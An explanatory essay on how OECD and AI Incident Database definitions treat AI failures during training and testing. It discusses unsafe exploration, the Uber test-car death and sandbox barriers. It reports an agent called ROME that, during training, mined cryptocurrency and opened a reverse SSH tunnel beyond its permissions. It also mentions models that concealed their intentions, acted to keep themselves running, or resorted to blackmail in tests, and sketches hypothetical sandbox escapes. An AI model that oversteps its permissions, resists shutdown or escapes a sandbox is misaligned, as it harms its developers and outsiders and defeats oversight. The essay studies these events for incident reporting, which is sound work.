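# AI failures in training and testing that harm-based incident definitions leave out

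## How AI systems fail before release, and what an incident record is

An AI incident record is an entry in a public collection of events in which an AI system did damage or came close to it. Typical entries describe a self-driving car that killed a pedestrian, or a facial recognition system that led police to arrest an innocent person. The people who keep these collections mostly choose entries by looking for harm. Many AI failures happen while developers are still training or testing a system, so they harm nobody outside the company or laboratory building it. These failures rarely appear in the collections, even when other developers could learn from them.

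### From training to release

In reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error, the system (the *agent*) takes an action, receives a number that scores the result (the *reward*), and adjusts itself so that well-scored actions become more likely. Engineers do this in a simulator when possible, and otherwise on real machines or software. Next, the developer or an outside evaluator tests the system by giving it tasks and opportunities to misbehave, usually inside a *sandbox*, a closed computing environment meant to keep its actions away from real people and systems. The developer's own staff may then use the system for their work, such as writing code, before it is released to outside users. These stages can overlap, since a developer can keep training a system that is already on sale.

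A *training-time failure* is unwanted behaviour by an AI system while it is still learning, whether in simulation or in contact with real systems. A *pre-release failure* is any failure that happens before the developer offers the system to users, so it also includes failures during testing and internal use.

### Unsafe exploration, side effects and oversight failure

*Unsafe exploration* happens when a learning system tries dangerous or damaging actions to find out what they do. For example, a cleaning robot that is still learning to mop might push the wet mop into an electrical outlet. A *side effect* is a change to the surroundings that the task did not require and the objective did not penalise. A robot rewarded only for moving a box across a room might knock over a vase in its path. *Oversight failure* happens when people or monitoring tools do not notice, or do not correct, what a system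 does wrong. An agent might delete files overnight, for instance, and nobody opens the log that records the deletions for a week.

The mop and the vase both come from Amodei, Olah and colleagues' *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), which set out five practical research problems about accidents in machine learning. Safe exploration already had a sizeable literature, and the paper contributed by placing it on a common agenda. Side effects had received much less attention, so the paper had to define the problem. A designer can subtract reward for breaking the vase, but a room contains too many things like vases to list. Penalising every change to the room does not work either, because the robot would then resist changes that people make. Exploration has a similar difficulty. Engineers can program a robot helicopter to climb whenever it gets too near the ground. Rules like this work when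 engineers know in advance the few things that can go wrong, but an agent that runs a power grid can fail in far more ways than anyone will write down.

The same paper's section on "scalable oversight" covers only part of what oversight failure means here. It describes a designer who cannot carefully check every action and so trains the system on signals that are easier to check, such as whether any dirt is visible, but that do not quite match what the designer wants. Oversight also fails when a monitor misses an escape attempt during a test, though this has nothing to do with the training signal.

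Researchers at DeepMind later sorted problems like these into broader groups. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) used two, specification and robustness, and Ortega, Maini and colleagues added assurance in 2018. In the definitions given by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, specification concerns whether the system's behaviour matches its designer's intentions, robustness whether it stays within safe limits in unfamiliar settings, and assurance whether human operators can analyse and understand it. *Safe Machine Learning*, the outline of a workshop at the machine-learning conference ICLR, credits the division to the 2018 work. It puts side effects under specification, safe exploration under robustness, and monitoring and interruption under assurance, so oversight failure also belongs under assurance.

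Exploration counts as a robustness problem because nearly every setting is unfamiliar to a system that has only begun to learn. The fit is imperfect, because somebody still has to specify which actions are unsafe, and a robot can hardly avoid an outlet that its designers forgot to mark as dangerous.

These groupings all sort failures by cause. The broken vase is a specification failure whether it happens in a customer's house or in a simulator. But Amodei and colleagues define an "accident" as harmful and unexpected results from a system that someone "designed and deployed" for a task. Read strictly, that definition excludes much of their own section on exploration. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) quotes the same definition and re-examines three of the problems through real-world use cases, so it also focuses on systems after release.

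### Why these failures cluster before release

An AI system that learns by trial and error has to find out which actions fail, while a finished system mostly repeats what worked. In one common exploration method, the agent picks an action at random some fraction of the time, regardless of danger. In another, it treats untried actions as promising until experience shows otherwise. Ray, Achiam and Amodei, in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, point out that standard agents which learn without a stored memory of past experience or a model of the world "must continually experience unsafe events in order to learn about them".

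Testing adds more failures because developers deliberately look for them. For example, a tester who wants to know whether an agent will misuse a password leaves one where the agent can find it. The number of failures found therefore depends heavily on how hard the testers tried, and a company that lists many failures may have tested more carefully than its competitors.

Simulation keeps most of this harmless, but Amodei and colleagues thought some real-world exploration would probably always be necessary, because simulators cannot capture every complex situation. Ray and colleagues expected training to shift towards the real world, especially for systems that interact with people.

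The clustering argument is much stronger for exploration than for the other two kinds of failure. If a robot's objective leaves out vases and no tester notices, the robot will keep breaking vases after release, and in more houses. Oversight can also get worse after release, because there are more copies of the system to watch. Training and testing still provide the first chance to see such faults, when they are easy to fix.

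### Counting violations during training

Researchers in reinforcement learning already count unsafe exploration. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019) introduced a set of simulated tasks for agents that should be safe even while they learn, like a self-driving car that learns to avoid accidents without having any. A simulated robot has to reach a goal, press a button or push a box while avoiding danger zones, moving objects and small blocks that stand for vases. Each step yields a reward for progress and a separate cost, which is 1 if the robot did something unsafe and 0 if it did not. The experimenter sets a limit on the average cost per episode (one attempt of fixed length).

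In Ray and colleagues' experiments, each episode lasted 1,000 steps, of which at most 25 could be unsafe. The simpler robots trained for 10 million steps, or 10,000 episodes. A run with exactly 25 unsafe steps in every episode would log 250,000 unsafe steps and still satisfy the constraint. Ray and colleagues prefer to measure the *cost rate*, which is the total cost divided by the total number of steps, or 0.025 for this run. Averaged over 18 tasks, one standard constrained method had about a quarter of the unconstrained version's cost rate, but also only about a quarter of its reward.

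A newer measure counts only the excess. Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026), in *CRAX*, take the agent's cost per episode at successive points in training, keep whatever lies above the limit, average it over the whole of training and divide by the limit. They call the result cumulative violation. An invented run of 10,000 episodes, with the limit again at 25, shows how the two measures differ:

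| Part of training | Unsafe steps per episode | Excess over the limit | Total unsafe steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter | 75 | 50 | 187,500 |
| Second quarter | 35 | 10 | 87,500 |
| Third quarter | 25 | 0 | 62,500 |
| Last quarter | 15 | 0 | 37,500 |

The excess averages 15 over the four quarters, so the cumulative violation is 15/25, or 0.6. The cost rate is 375,000 unsafe steps out of 10 million, or 0.0375. Someone who looked only at the finished agent would see 15 unsafe steps per episode and call it safe. Ray and colleagues argue against counting only the excess, saying that an unsafe step carries about the same risk whether it falls above or below the limit. That seems right for measuring how many dangerous things happened. The excess is more useful for testing whether a training method can keep to a limit.

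Experiments also show that a finished agent can meet a safety limit it broke during training. Tomilin and colleagues compared four training methods on a task in which a simulated humanoid had to walk forward under a speed limit. All four met the safety limit at the end, but three had broken it along the way, one of them by more than the entire allowance on average. The fourth stayed within the limit throughout but barely learned the task. On two other tasks, pushing a block and circling inside a boundary, every method broke the limit noticeably. The researchers attribute this to the agent having to discover what is unsafe before it can avoid it.

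Nobody could file each of these violations as an incident. The *CRAX* experiments ran for trillions of simulated steps, which a single graphics processor completed in two weeks. In this literature, a violation is a point on a learning curve. An outsider might be interested in the exceptional ones, such as a violation on real equipment.

### What an incident record is for

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) lists several uses for incident reports, among them preventing past harms from recurring, identifying new risks, checking whether safety measures work and estimating risks for insurance. Some of these uses depend on harm more than others. An agent that finds an unexpected way out of a sandbox has revealed a new risk even if it caused no harm. But an insurer needs to know how often failures lead to losses, and a contained test is poor evidence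 of that. The paper counts *near misses*, events that could have caused harm but did not, as incidents, though it found no consensus definition of an AI incident as of July 2025.

Aviation is the usual model for incident records. The AI Incident Database's *Defining an “AI Incident”* explains that in aviation an accident involves substantial damage or loss of life, while an incident substantially raises the risk of one. A small cockpit fire that the crew quickly puts out is an incident, but it becomes an accident if it burns them. The page says that deaths per passenger mile have fallen 81-fold since 1970, partly thanks to the practice of recording and studying both accidents and incidents. It does not estimate how much this practice contributed, and better aircraft and training would have saved many lives anyway. "Incident" in aviation thus covers events without serious harm, which is close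 to the reverse of how some AI definitions use the word.

In 2024 the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, defined an *AI incident* as an event that leads to one of four kinds of harm, and an *AI hazard* as one that plausibly could. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* explains that the monitor (AIM) automatically collects both from news articles as evidence for policy makers.

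The *AI Incident Database* (AIID) is a public archive whose human editors record publicly documented allegations of harm or near harm (Atherton and McGregor, *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, 2026). *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024) says the database's goal is to make similar incidents less likely.

That goal seems to favour recording failures early, before anyone gets hurt. But the AI Incident Database's *About* page describes a repository of problems "experienced in the real world", and most training failures don't happen there. The number of failures is also a practical constraint. In 2024 the whole archive held just over 750 incidents, while a single well-behaved Safety Gym run has 250,000 unsafe steps.

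The technical categories carry over to such an archive. For the AI Incident Database's *CSETv0*, annotators from CSET classified 100 of the database's incidents by cause and found specification problems in 45, robustness problems in 35 and assurance problems in 16, with 22 unclear (an incident can have more than one cause). They were less sure about harm, marking 41 incidents as having caused it, 15 as near misses and 44 as unclear or unknown.

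### Six test cases

Applying the definitions to the same six cases makes them easier to compare. The cases below run roughly from failures that affect nothing real to one that reaches a *third party*, meaning a person or organisation that neither develops nor tests the system. A *barrier* is any safeguard between a failure and harm, such as a sandbox, a monitor or a person able to stop the run. In cases 4 to 6, the agent may behave the same way up to the last step, and only the barriers differ.

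1. **A simulated robot breaks simulated objects.** It is learning to cross a room and knocks over blocks that stand for vases. This is ordinary training, and there is nothing physical to break.

2. **A laboratory robot breaks its own gripper while exploring.** The damage is real and costs money, but the developer owns the gripper and chose to take the risk.

3. **An agent in training uses its developer's computers for a purpose nobody assigned.** Nothing breaks, though the developer loses computing time. If the staff find out only weeks later, there has been an oversight failure too.

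4. **An agent under test tries to leave its sandbox, and the sandbox holds.** The testers may have set up the temptation themselves, and the barrier did what they built it to do.

5. **The agent gets out of the sandbox, and an outside company blocks it before it does damage.** The developer's own barrier has failed. What prevented harm was the security of a company that had no part in the test.

6. **The agent gets into a third party's systems.** No barrier stopped it in time, as happened in two tests in 2026. The system is still unreleased, but the people affected are now outsiders.

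## Harm as the test for an AI incident

The OECD defines an AI incident by the harm it causes. The definition does not limit when in a system's life the event must happen, so a failure in training or testing qualifies if it causes one of the listed kinds of harm. It is less clear whether harm to the developer alone is enough.

### The wording

Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI incidents and related terms*, define an AI incident as a circumstance, or one or more events, in which harm results "directly or indirectly" from how people develop or use an AI system, or from its malfunction. The harm must be of at least one of four kinds:

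- (a) injury to people or damage to their health;
- (b) disruption to the running of critical infrastructure;
- (c) violations of human rights, or breaches of laws that protect fundamental, labour or intellectual property rights;
- (d) harm to property, communities or the environment.

The paper was written for the OECD, which had first reviewed more than 30 standards, laws and other frameworks. The OECD still uses the paper's wording for its incident monitor.

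The definition's opening phrase covers a single crash, a lasting situation or a series of smaller events. Perset and Aranda add that small incidents can accumulate into a serious one. They give no rule for where one series ends and the next begins, so ten similar failures in one training run could count as one incident or ten.

Because the definition covers "development, use or malfunction", a system that works exactly as built can still be part of an incident. Use includes deliberate or accidental misuse. Perset and Aranda based the definition partly on the EU's draft definition of a serious incident, which mentions malfunctions but not development.

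"Directly or indirectly" covers events in which a person made the decisive mistake. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) turns the definition into a reporting form with 29 items, seven of them mandatory. One mandatory item is how the AI system is related to the incident, with possible answers including direct cause, contributing factor, failure to act and human error.

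Perset and Aranda's notes widen the four harms. Health includes mental health, critical infrastructure can include financial and electoral systems, and damage to a person's reputation comes under (c). Category (d) is the widest because "property" includes financial losses and damage to an organisation's reputation. A software agent that misbehaves during training rarely injures anyone or cuts off the electricity, so if its failure counts as an incident, it will usually be under (d).

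The definition also sets no minimum amount of harm. Perset and Aranda define two higher grades. A *serious AI incident* involves a death or comparably grave harm, and an *AI disaster* is a serious incident that disrupts a whole community or society. They describe serious incidents as "substantial, material", which implies that the harm in an ordinary incident can be quite small.

### Harm before release

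Perset and Aranda state that developing an AI system can cause harm before the system is "broadly deployed". Their example is a developer who infringes copyright by training a model on proprietary information. This example applies even before a limited release, because a developer can copy the material before anyone outside has used the model.

The copyright example fits this topic poorly because the developer breaks the law, which can happen even when the training run goes perfectly. Perset and Aranda give no example of harm from something a system does while it is still learning, but their wording covers such harm. Training is part of development, so if a robot in training breaks a visitor's arm, its development has led to an injury.

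A half-trained agent is already an AI system under the OECD's definition, which covers a machine-based system that infers from its inputs how to produce outputs, such as decisions, that can influence physical or virtual environments. An agent does this from its first day of training, though badly. The simulated robot in case 1 also fits, since a simulator is a virtual environment. The only reason its broken vases don't count as an incident is that they harm nobody and nothing.

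The reporting form also partly allows for events before release. A person can select research and development as the business function. But when the form asks how widely the system is deployed, the smallest option is a pilot project, so someone reporting a failure in training would have to choose "other" or skip the question.

### A death during testing

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The fullest account is the US National Transportation Safety Board's crash report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The car was on its second lap of an established test route. Uber's experimental software was driving, and an employee sat behind the wheel to take over if necessary.

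The software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact but never recognised her as a pedestrian. It classified her variously as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, and discarded its record of her movement whenever the classification changed, so it could not predict where she was going. Its designers had not allowed for people crossing away from a crosswalk. They had also designed it not to brake hard in an emergency and to rely on the operator instead. The operator was looking down towards her phone until about a second before the crash.

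Volvo, which built the car, had fitted its own automatic emergency braking, but this switched off whenever Uber's software was in control because the two companies considered the systems incompatible. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's path. Its braking system avoided the collision in 17 of them and slowed the car to under 10 miles per hour in the other three.

The investigators named the operator's inattention as the probable cause and listed Uber's weak risk assessment and poor supervision of its operators among the contributing factors. If an AI incident required the AI system to be the direct cause, Uber could have argued that this was a human failure. That argument fails under the OECD's wording, because the software's failure to recognise a pedestrian led at least indirectly to her death. The crash would also count as a serious incident, since someone died.

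The AI Incident Database lists the crash as *Incident 4*, with 25 news reports attached. The database applies its own rules rather than the OECD's, but the entry shows that a test that kills someone can be recorded as an incident. An automatic classification labels the timing "Post-deployment", although the system was still in development. That label is defensible in a loose sense because the car was on a public road, but a researcher who used the field to find pre-release failures would miss this one.

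### Whether the harm must reach an outsider

Herzberg was a third party, with no role in developing or testing the car, but the definition does not require the victim to be one. Harm (a) concerns injury to "a person", which includes a test driver or a laboratory engineer. If the car had hit a wall and killed its operator, few people would deny that an incident had occurred. A rule that counts only harm to outsiders could therefore apply at most to property damage and financial loss.

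Even there, the wording does not exclude harm to the developer. Perset and Aranda list organisations among those an incident can harm, and do not say that the developer's own organisation doesn't count. The form in Perset and colleagues includes businesses and workers among the affected parties, with no exception for the company that built the system. Developers' own staff can submit reports. The form requires the type of harm but makes the affected party optional, so a complete report may not show whose property was damaged.

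Under a literal reading of the definition, case 2 is an incident because the laboratory robot broke its gripper while exploring, and a gripper is property. Case 3 is also an incident. The agent broke nothing when it used its developer's computers for an unassigned purpose, but computing time costs money, and financial loss counts as harm to property.

### The ROME agent

Something close to case 3 happened at the Chinese technology company Alibaba. A team there was using reinforcement learning to train ROME, a software agent for programming and other multi-step computer tasks. *Let It Flow* (2025), the team's technical report, describes what happened.

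Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged a burst of security violations coming from servers used to train an AI agent. Some of the traffic looked like attempts to reach other machines on the internal network, and some looked like cryptocurrency mining. The team first suspected a misconfigured network or an outside intruder. But the violations recurred at irregular intervals over several training runs, so the engineers compared the times of the firewall's alerts with their training logs. The suspicious traffic coincided with episodes in which the agent was using tools and running code, and the logs showed the agent starting the steps that produced it.

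Nobody had prompted the agent to mine, and its tasks did not require it. The agent had also opened a connection to a computer outside Alibaba. The team attributed all this to side effects of letting an agent use tools during reinforcement learning. Live Science's *An experimental AI agent broke out of its testing environment* adds that the origin of the mining is unclear, and suggests that ROME's training data may have included material about it. Oversight also partly failed, because a general security tool caught the problem after the measurements the team used to follow training had given no warning.

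As far as outsiders can tell, the losses were modest. The mining took computing power from training and raised the team's costs, though the team gives no figure. The team also mentions "legal and reputational exposure", which is a risk of harm rather than harm itself. It reports no damage to anyone else and does not identify the owner of the outside computer. Afterwards, the team built new training examples to teach the agent to avoid such behaviour. It also tightened the agent's restrictions, according to Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* (2026).

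The OECD monitor's entry for the event, *Alibaba AI Agent ROME Engages in Unauthorized Crypto Mining and Network Tunneling* (2026), lists the affected party as business, the harm as economic or property harm, and the business function as research and development. These classifications suggest that a developer's own loss counts as harm, but the entry is weak evidence of what the OECD thinks about such losses. An AI model wrote it, and its explanation of why the event qualifies does not mention ROME. The explanation instead concerns other stories from a news article, including a wrongful-death lawsuit over a chatbot and coding tools that caused outages. The OECD also warns readers not to treat the monitor's contents as its official view.

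### Two readings of a developer's loss

On a literal reading, any loss the AI system causes its developer is harm to property. This reading has the advantage of including ROME, which other companies training similar agents would want to know about. Perset and colleagues write that the reporting framework is meant to let organisations and policy makers learn from harms elsewhere and prevent repeats.

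Without a minimum level of harm, the definition would cover too many events. A worn-out motor would count, and so might an expensive training run that produced a useless model. Uber's test programme gives an idea of how many such events there could be. Five days before Herzberg's death, Robbie Miller, a manager in the company's testing operations, emailed executives a warning about safety. According to the BBC's *Uber told self-drive cars unsafe days before accident*, he wrote that a test car was damaged nearly every other day in February, and he usually blamed either the operators or the self-driving technology. Fortune (2018) reported that The Information, the news site that published the email, had checked the email's claims with current and former staff.

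That would be about a dozen damaged cars in one month. According to the NTSB, Uber's records list 37 other crashes and incidents between September 2016 and March 2018, or about two a month. The lower figure includes only cars that were driving themselves, which may explain much of the gap.

The alternative is to treat a developer's own losses as an ordinary cost of research. A regulator would not count a chemist's broken flask as harm, and a robotics laboratory that lets a machine learn by trial and error has budgeted for broken parts. The copyright example slightly supports this reading, since the people harmed are rights holders outside the developer. But it is only one example, and Perset and Aranda do not say that only harm to outsiders counts.

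This reading excludes the gripper, but it also excludes ROME, and it makes an event's classification depend on who owns the equipment. If a university trained the same agent on a computing cluster shared by several departments, the mining would delay other people's work, and the event would count as an incident even though the agent had behaved the same way.

It would not remove most of Uber's crashes either. In 33 of the 37, another vehicle hit the test car, and that vehicle was presumably damaged too. Somebody would still have to decide whether the software had contributed, for example by braking when the driver behind did not expect it. The test car hit something in only two cases. In one it hit a bent post in a bicycle lane, and in the other the operator hit a parked car while steering away from oncoming traffic. In the remaining two cases, passing pedestrians vandalised the car.

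A compromise would count a developer's loss only when the developer had not knowingly accepted that kind of risk. The laboratory expected to break grippers, whereas Alibaba's engineers did not expect to pay for cryptocurrency mining. The three approaches give these results:

| Event | Count every loss | Count only outsiders' losses | Count outsiders' losses and the developer's unexpected ones |
|---|---|---|---|
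| Robot in training injures its own engineer | Incident | Incident, because injury counts whoever suffers it | Incident |
| Robot breaks its gripper while exploring (case 2) | Incident | Not an incident | Not an incident |
| ROME mines cryptocurrency on Alibaba's servers | Incident | Not an incident | Incident |
| Test car's software steers it into a stranger's parked car | Incident | Incident | Incident |

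The compromise is better suited to learning from failures than either of the others, but the definition contains no such condition. The condition would also be hard to check, because only the developer knows which risks it accepted, and a company that wanted to avoid a report could say afterwards that it had expected the loss.

Reputational harm is also a problem for the literal reading. According to Axios, the AI company Anthropic faced a backlash in May 2025 after its own researchers found that its Claude 4 Opus model could conceal its intentions and act to keep itself running. If the backlash counts as reputational harm to an organisation, and the model's behaviour indirectly led to it, then a finding that hurt nobody became an AI incident because the company published it. A competitor that found the same thing and did not publish it would have had no incident. The drafters can hardly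 have intended this, so even someone who counts a developer's financial losses as harm should probably exclude bad press that follows an honest disclosure.

Based on the definition's wording alone, the literal reading is stronger, and ROME is an AI incident. But Perset and Aranda call their definitions preliminary and leave each jurisdiction to decide which incidents to address, so a regulator could adopt the definition and still exclude developers' own losses.

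## Plausible harm and the OECD hazard category

Most failures in training and testing harm nobody, not even the developer, so they are not incidents under the OECD's definition. Many still fit the OECD's other category, the AI hazard.

### The hazard definition

Perset and Aranda define an *AI hazard* using the same terms and the same four harms as an incident, but a hazard only has to be something that "could plausibly lead to an AI incident". A *serious AI hazard* could plausibly lead to a serious incident or an AI disaster, so its definition adds a fifth harm, disruption that may exceed a community's or society's ability to cope. Several small hazards can add up to a serious one.

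The notes to the definition make the category broad. Near misses count as hazards, and so do AI-related risks, to the extent that they could lead to incidents. Hazards can exist at any stage of a system's life cycle and include features of its design, training and operating context as well as the model itself.

The definition covers a "circumstance" as well as an event, so a hazard can exist before anything happens. A sandbox with a vulnerability is a hazard even before an agent finds the vulnerability. Under this wording, Uber's test cars were a hazard as soon as they drove on public roads without hard emergency braking, long before one of them killed Elaine Herzberg.

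The OECD's definition of a hazard does not require a system to have been released, so it can already cover most failures in training and testing. A developer or regulator who wanted to record these failures would not need a new definition. How many it covers depends on the meaning of "plausibly", which Perset and Aranda do not define.

### How near misses became hazards

The OECD's experts began with narrower categories. *Stocktaking for the Development of an AI Incident Definition* (Perset, Aranda et al., 2023) describes a preliminary scale of hazard, near miss, incident and severe incident. A near miss was an event in which an AI system almost caused harm, and circumstance rather than a safety measure prevented it. A hazard was a known deployment with a particular risk of causing incidents. A looser draft definition in the same paper covered any situation in which a risk, or the perception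 of one, was relevant to a possible harm.

For example, a self-driving car model that is on sale with known defects is a hazard. When one of these cars fails to stop at an intersection, the failure is a near miss if the car hits nothing and an incident if it causes harm.

This scheme would have worked badly for tests. When a sandbox stops an escape attempt (case 4), a safety measure has prevented the harm, so the attempt is not a near miss. The system is also unreleased, so it is not a hazard under the narrower draft. Case 5 is hard to classify because the outside company's security was a safety measure for the company but luck for the developer.

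The experts later counted near misses as hazards, because it was hard to determine objectively when an event had come close to causing an incident. The AI Incident Database still separates near harms from harms that have yet to occur. Under the merged category, the contained escape attempt can now count as a hazard, since it no longer matters what prevented the harm. But someone still has to judge whether harm was plausible, which is much like judging whether it came close to happening, with a lower threshold.

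### Two readings of "could plausibly lead to"

"Plausible harm" can mean that the event itself might have caused harm if something had gone a little differently (the *event reading*), or that the same kind of behaviour would cause harm if it happened again after release (the *recurrence reading*).

The OECD's notes mention both events that "could have led" to an incident and risks that "could lead" to one. The European Commission's 2021 proposal for the EU's AI Act also covered both, defining a serious incident as one that "leads, might have led or might lead" to serious harm, as Perset and colleagues quote it in their stocktaking paper. The text that the European Parliament adopted in March 2024 kept only "leads".

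The two readings give different results for the first five test cases:

| Case | Could this event have caused harm? | Would the behaviour cause harm after release? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Simulated robot breaks simulated vases | No | Yes, if the finished robot still does it |
| 2. Laboratory robot breaks its gripper | Only if a person or someone else's property was within reach | Yes, if the finished robot still does it |
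| 3. Agent uses its developer's computers for its own purpose | Depends on what else it touched | Yes, on a customer's computers |
| 4. Agent tries to leave its sandbox, which holds | Depends on how reliable the sandbox was and what lay outside | Yes |
| 5. Agent gets out and an outside company blocks it | Yes | Yes |

Cases 2 and 3 are already incidents for anyone who counts a developer's own losses, so the table matters most to people who don't count them. The ROME agent connected to an outside computer through a reverse SSH tunnel, which starts from inside a network and gives the computer at the other end a way in, past filters that only inspect incoming traffic. *Let It Flow* describes the danger in those terms. Whoever controlled the outside computer might have used the tunnel to get into Alibaba's servers, so the event itself could have led to further harm. The behaviour would also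 be harmful after release, because a customer whose agent mined cryptocurrency would pay for the computing time. ROME is therefore a hazard on both readings, even for someone who denies that it was an incident.

Case 4 may not count as a hazard at all under the event reading. Suppose the testers plant a fake password that opens only a fake server with no connection to real systems. The agent uses the password, but this could not have led to harm even if events had gone differently. Yet the test has shown that the agent will use a password it was not given, and a future customer would want to know that.

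The OECD's monitor has applied the recurrence reading to experiments. Its entry *Anthropic Finds Claude AI Can Engage in Deceptive and Harmful Behaviors* (2026) covers simulations in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 resorted to blackmail and cheating. The machine-written explanation calls this a hazard because the model could cause harm "if deployed or misused". The entry *OpenAI and Apollo Research Warn of Deceptive Behaviors in Advanced AI Models* (2025) also classifies experimental findings as a hazard, while noting that nobody had reported actual harm.

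The recurrence reading is too broad. Any behaviour that would do damage if it happened again counts as a hazard, and that includes almost everything. Each of the 250,000 unsafe steps in a well-behaved Safety Gym run would count, because a real robot that drove into real obstacles would break them.

A more sensible version also asks whether the behaviour is likely to survive until release. A robot that falls over in its first hour of training will probably have learned to walk by the end, so the fall is not a hazard. But if a robot's objective omits vases, it will go on breaking them, so even the first one it breaks in simulation is a hazard. This test excludes most unsafe exploration but keeps most side effects and oversight failures. It also requires a forecast, which the developer is best placed to make but also most tempted to make too optimistic. The test is harder to apply if the point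 is to warn others. Alibaba retrained its agent after the mining, which may have made a repeat at Alibaba unlikely, but another company training a similar agent would not have had that fix.

The event reading has the opposite weakness. Under it, the number of recorded hazards depends on the barriers as much as on the agent, so a developer with an excellent sandbox would have almost none to record, however badly its agents behaved inside it. That is a fair judgement of the developer, but the record would leave out much of what testing reveals about the agents.

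### Putting numbers on plausibility

Some invented figures show how much the answer depends on the exact question. An agent tries to leave a sandbox, and the sandbox fails to contain it with probability 0.02. If the agent gets out, it reaches an outside company whose security fails with probability 0.1. If both barriers fail, harm follows half the time. For now, assume the two barriers fail independently.

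| Question | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Will a single attempt cause harm? | 0.02 × 0.1 × 0.5 | 0.001 |
| The sandbox has already failed. Will harm follow? | 0.1 × 0.5 | 0.05 |
| Will 5,000 independent attempts cause harm at least once? | 1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰ | about 0.993 |

The agent and the barriers are the same in each row. Someone who considers a single attempt sees a 1 in 1,000 chance of harm and may reasonably call it implausible. The chance is fifty times as high for someone who has seen the sandbox fail, as in case 5. Over 5,000 attempts after release, about five would cause harm on average, so harm is nearly certain. Even 700 attempts would make harm slightly more likely than not.

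Hindsight is also a problem. Once the sandbox has held or the outside company has blocked the agent, the chance that this particular attempt caused harm is zero. To say that either event "could have" caused harm, we have to keep some facts fixed and let others vary. In the second row, we keep the sandbox's failure fixed and suppose that the company's security might have failed too. The OECD's definition has no rule for choosing which facts to vary.

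Multiplying the barriers' failure rates also tends to make harm look too unlikely. The product 0.02 × 0.1 is correct only if the second barrier is no more likely to fail when the first one has. Often the second is more likely to fail then, because the failures share a cause. Suppose half of the sandbox's failures come from a flaw in widely used software, the outside company runs the same software, and an agent that has used the flaw to escape the sandbox can always use it again against the company. The chance that both barriers fail is then 0.01 + (0.01 × 0.1), or 0.011 instead of 0.002. The chance of harm rises from 0.001 to 0.0055 per attempt, and from 0.05 to 0.275 once the sandbox has failed.

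The two systems in Uber's test car did not fail independently, because Volvo's emergency braking was off whenever Uber's software was driving. Multiplying their failure rates would have counted the braking as a safeguard even though it was never available when needed. Capable agents may themselves create a similar dependence between barriers, since the skill that gets an agent past one may well help it past the next.

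The 5,000 attempts can also depend on one another, and ignoring this overstates the chance of harm instead of understating it. If one sandbox in 1,000 has a hole through which every attempt leads to harm, and the other 999 are perfect, a single attempt in a randomly chosen sandbox has a 0.001 chance of causing harm. But 5,000 attempts in that same sandbox also have only a 0.001 chance of causing any harm, because either every attempt causes harm or none does. The 0.993 in the table is therefore an upper figure for attempts that share a sandbox, though the rare bad case would be far worse because all 5,000 attempts would cause harm.

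### How the US nuclear regulator judges near misses

Nuclear regulators have faced the same question for decades. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has an *accident sequence precursor* programme that estimates numerically how close events at power plants came to damaging a reactor's core. According to the National Academy of Engineering's *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004), the NRC set up the programme in the summer of 1979, shortly after the accident at Three Mile Island, and in 1982 published its first major report, which covered 1969 to 1979. The programme is still running, and the NRC released the *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2025 Annual Report* in June 2026.

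The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) explains the procedure. Plant operators must report certain events to the NRC. A national laboratory screens the reports against a list of criteria, such as a loss of outside power or the failure of a safety system, and discards about 85% of them. For each remaining event, an analyst changes the NRC's risk model of that plant to match what happened. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) describes how models of this type combine event trees, which map how an accident could unfold from a given start, with fault trees, which estimate how likely each safety system is to fail.

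If something disturbed the plant, such as a sudden shutdown, the analyst calculates the probability that core damage would follow. If safety equipment was out of order but nothing else happened, the analyst calculates how much this raised the probability of core damage over the whole time it was out of order. An event is normally a *precursor* if the result is at least 1 in a million, an important precursor at 1 in 10,000 and a significant one at 1 in 1,000. The NRC reports significant precursors to Congress.

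One significant precursor occurred in June 1985 at the Davis-Besse plant. The reactor shut down after one of the two main pumps feeding water to its steam generators stopped while the other was unavailable. An operator's mistake then cut off the emergency water supply, and a pressure relief valve failed to close properly. The crew restored the water and closed off the valve in time to prevent core damage. The NRC estimated the probability of core damage at 1 in 100.

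This is the event reading with a rule that the model treats the failures that occurred as given and assigns the remaining safeguards some probability of failing, as in the 0.05 calculation above. The analysts also look for overlapping problems. If an emergency generator fails its monthly test, for example, they may assume that it had not worked since the previous test, and check whether the other generator was down for maintenance on any of those days. Planned maintenance counts too, because no one has to be at fault.

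The results do not always match how alarming an event looked. At the Waterford plant in March 2024, a transformer failed and caught fire, and the reactor shut down automatically. According to the NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (2025), the probability of core damage was 6 in a million. The event did not count as a precursor, because for disturbances the NRC raises the threshold to the risk from a severe loss of cooling at the same plant, which at Waterford was 18 in a million. At the FitzPatrick plant, a failed gasket caused an oil leak in an emergency generator. That problem lasted 195 days and did count as a precursor. The equivalent in AI would be to take a sandbox hole that went unnoticed for six months more seriously than a dramatic escape attempt that could not have succeeded.

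### What AI would need to copy the programme

The programme relies on knowing in advance how a plant can fail. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, argue that this knowledge is lacking for the most advanced AI systems, which have general abilities and work in open-ended environments. These systems make opaque decisions and can fail in ways that hide the error. The paper, which draws on a workshop with 22 experts, also finds no consensus on the best available method for modelling AI risks.

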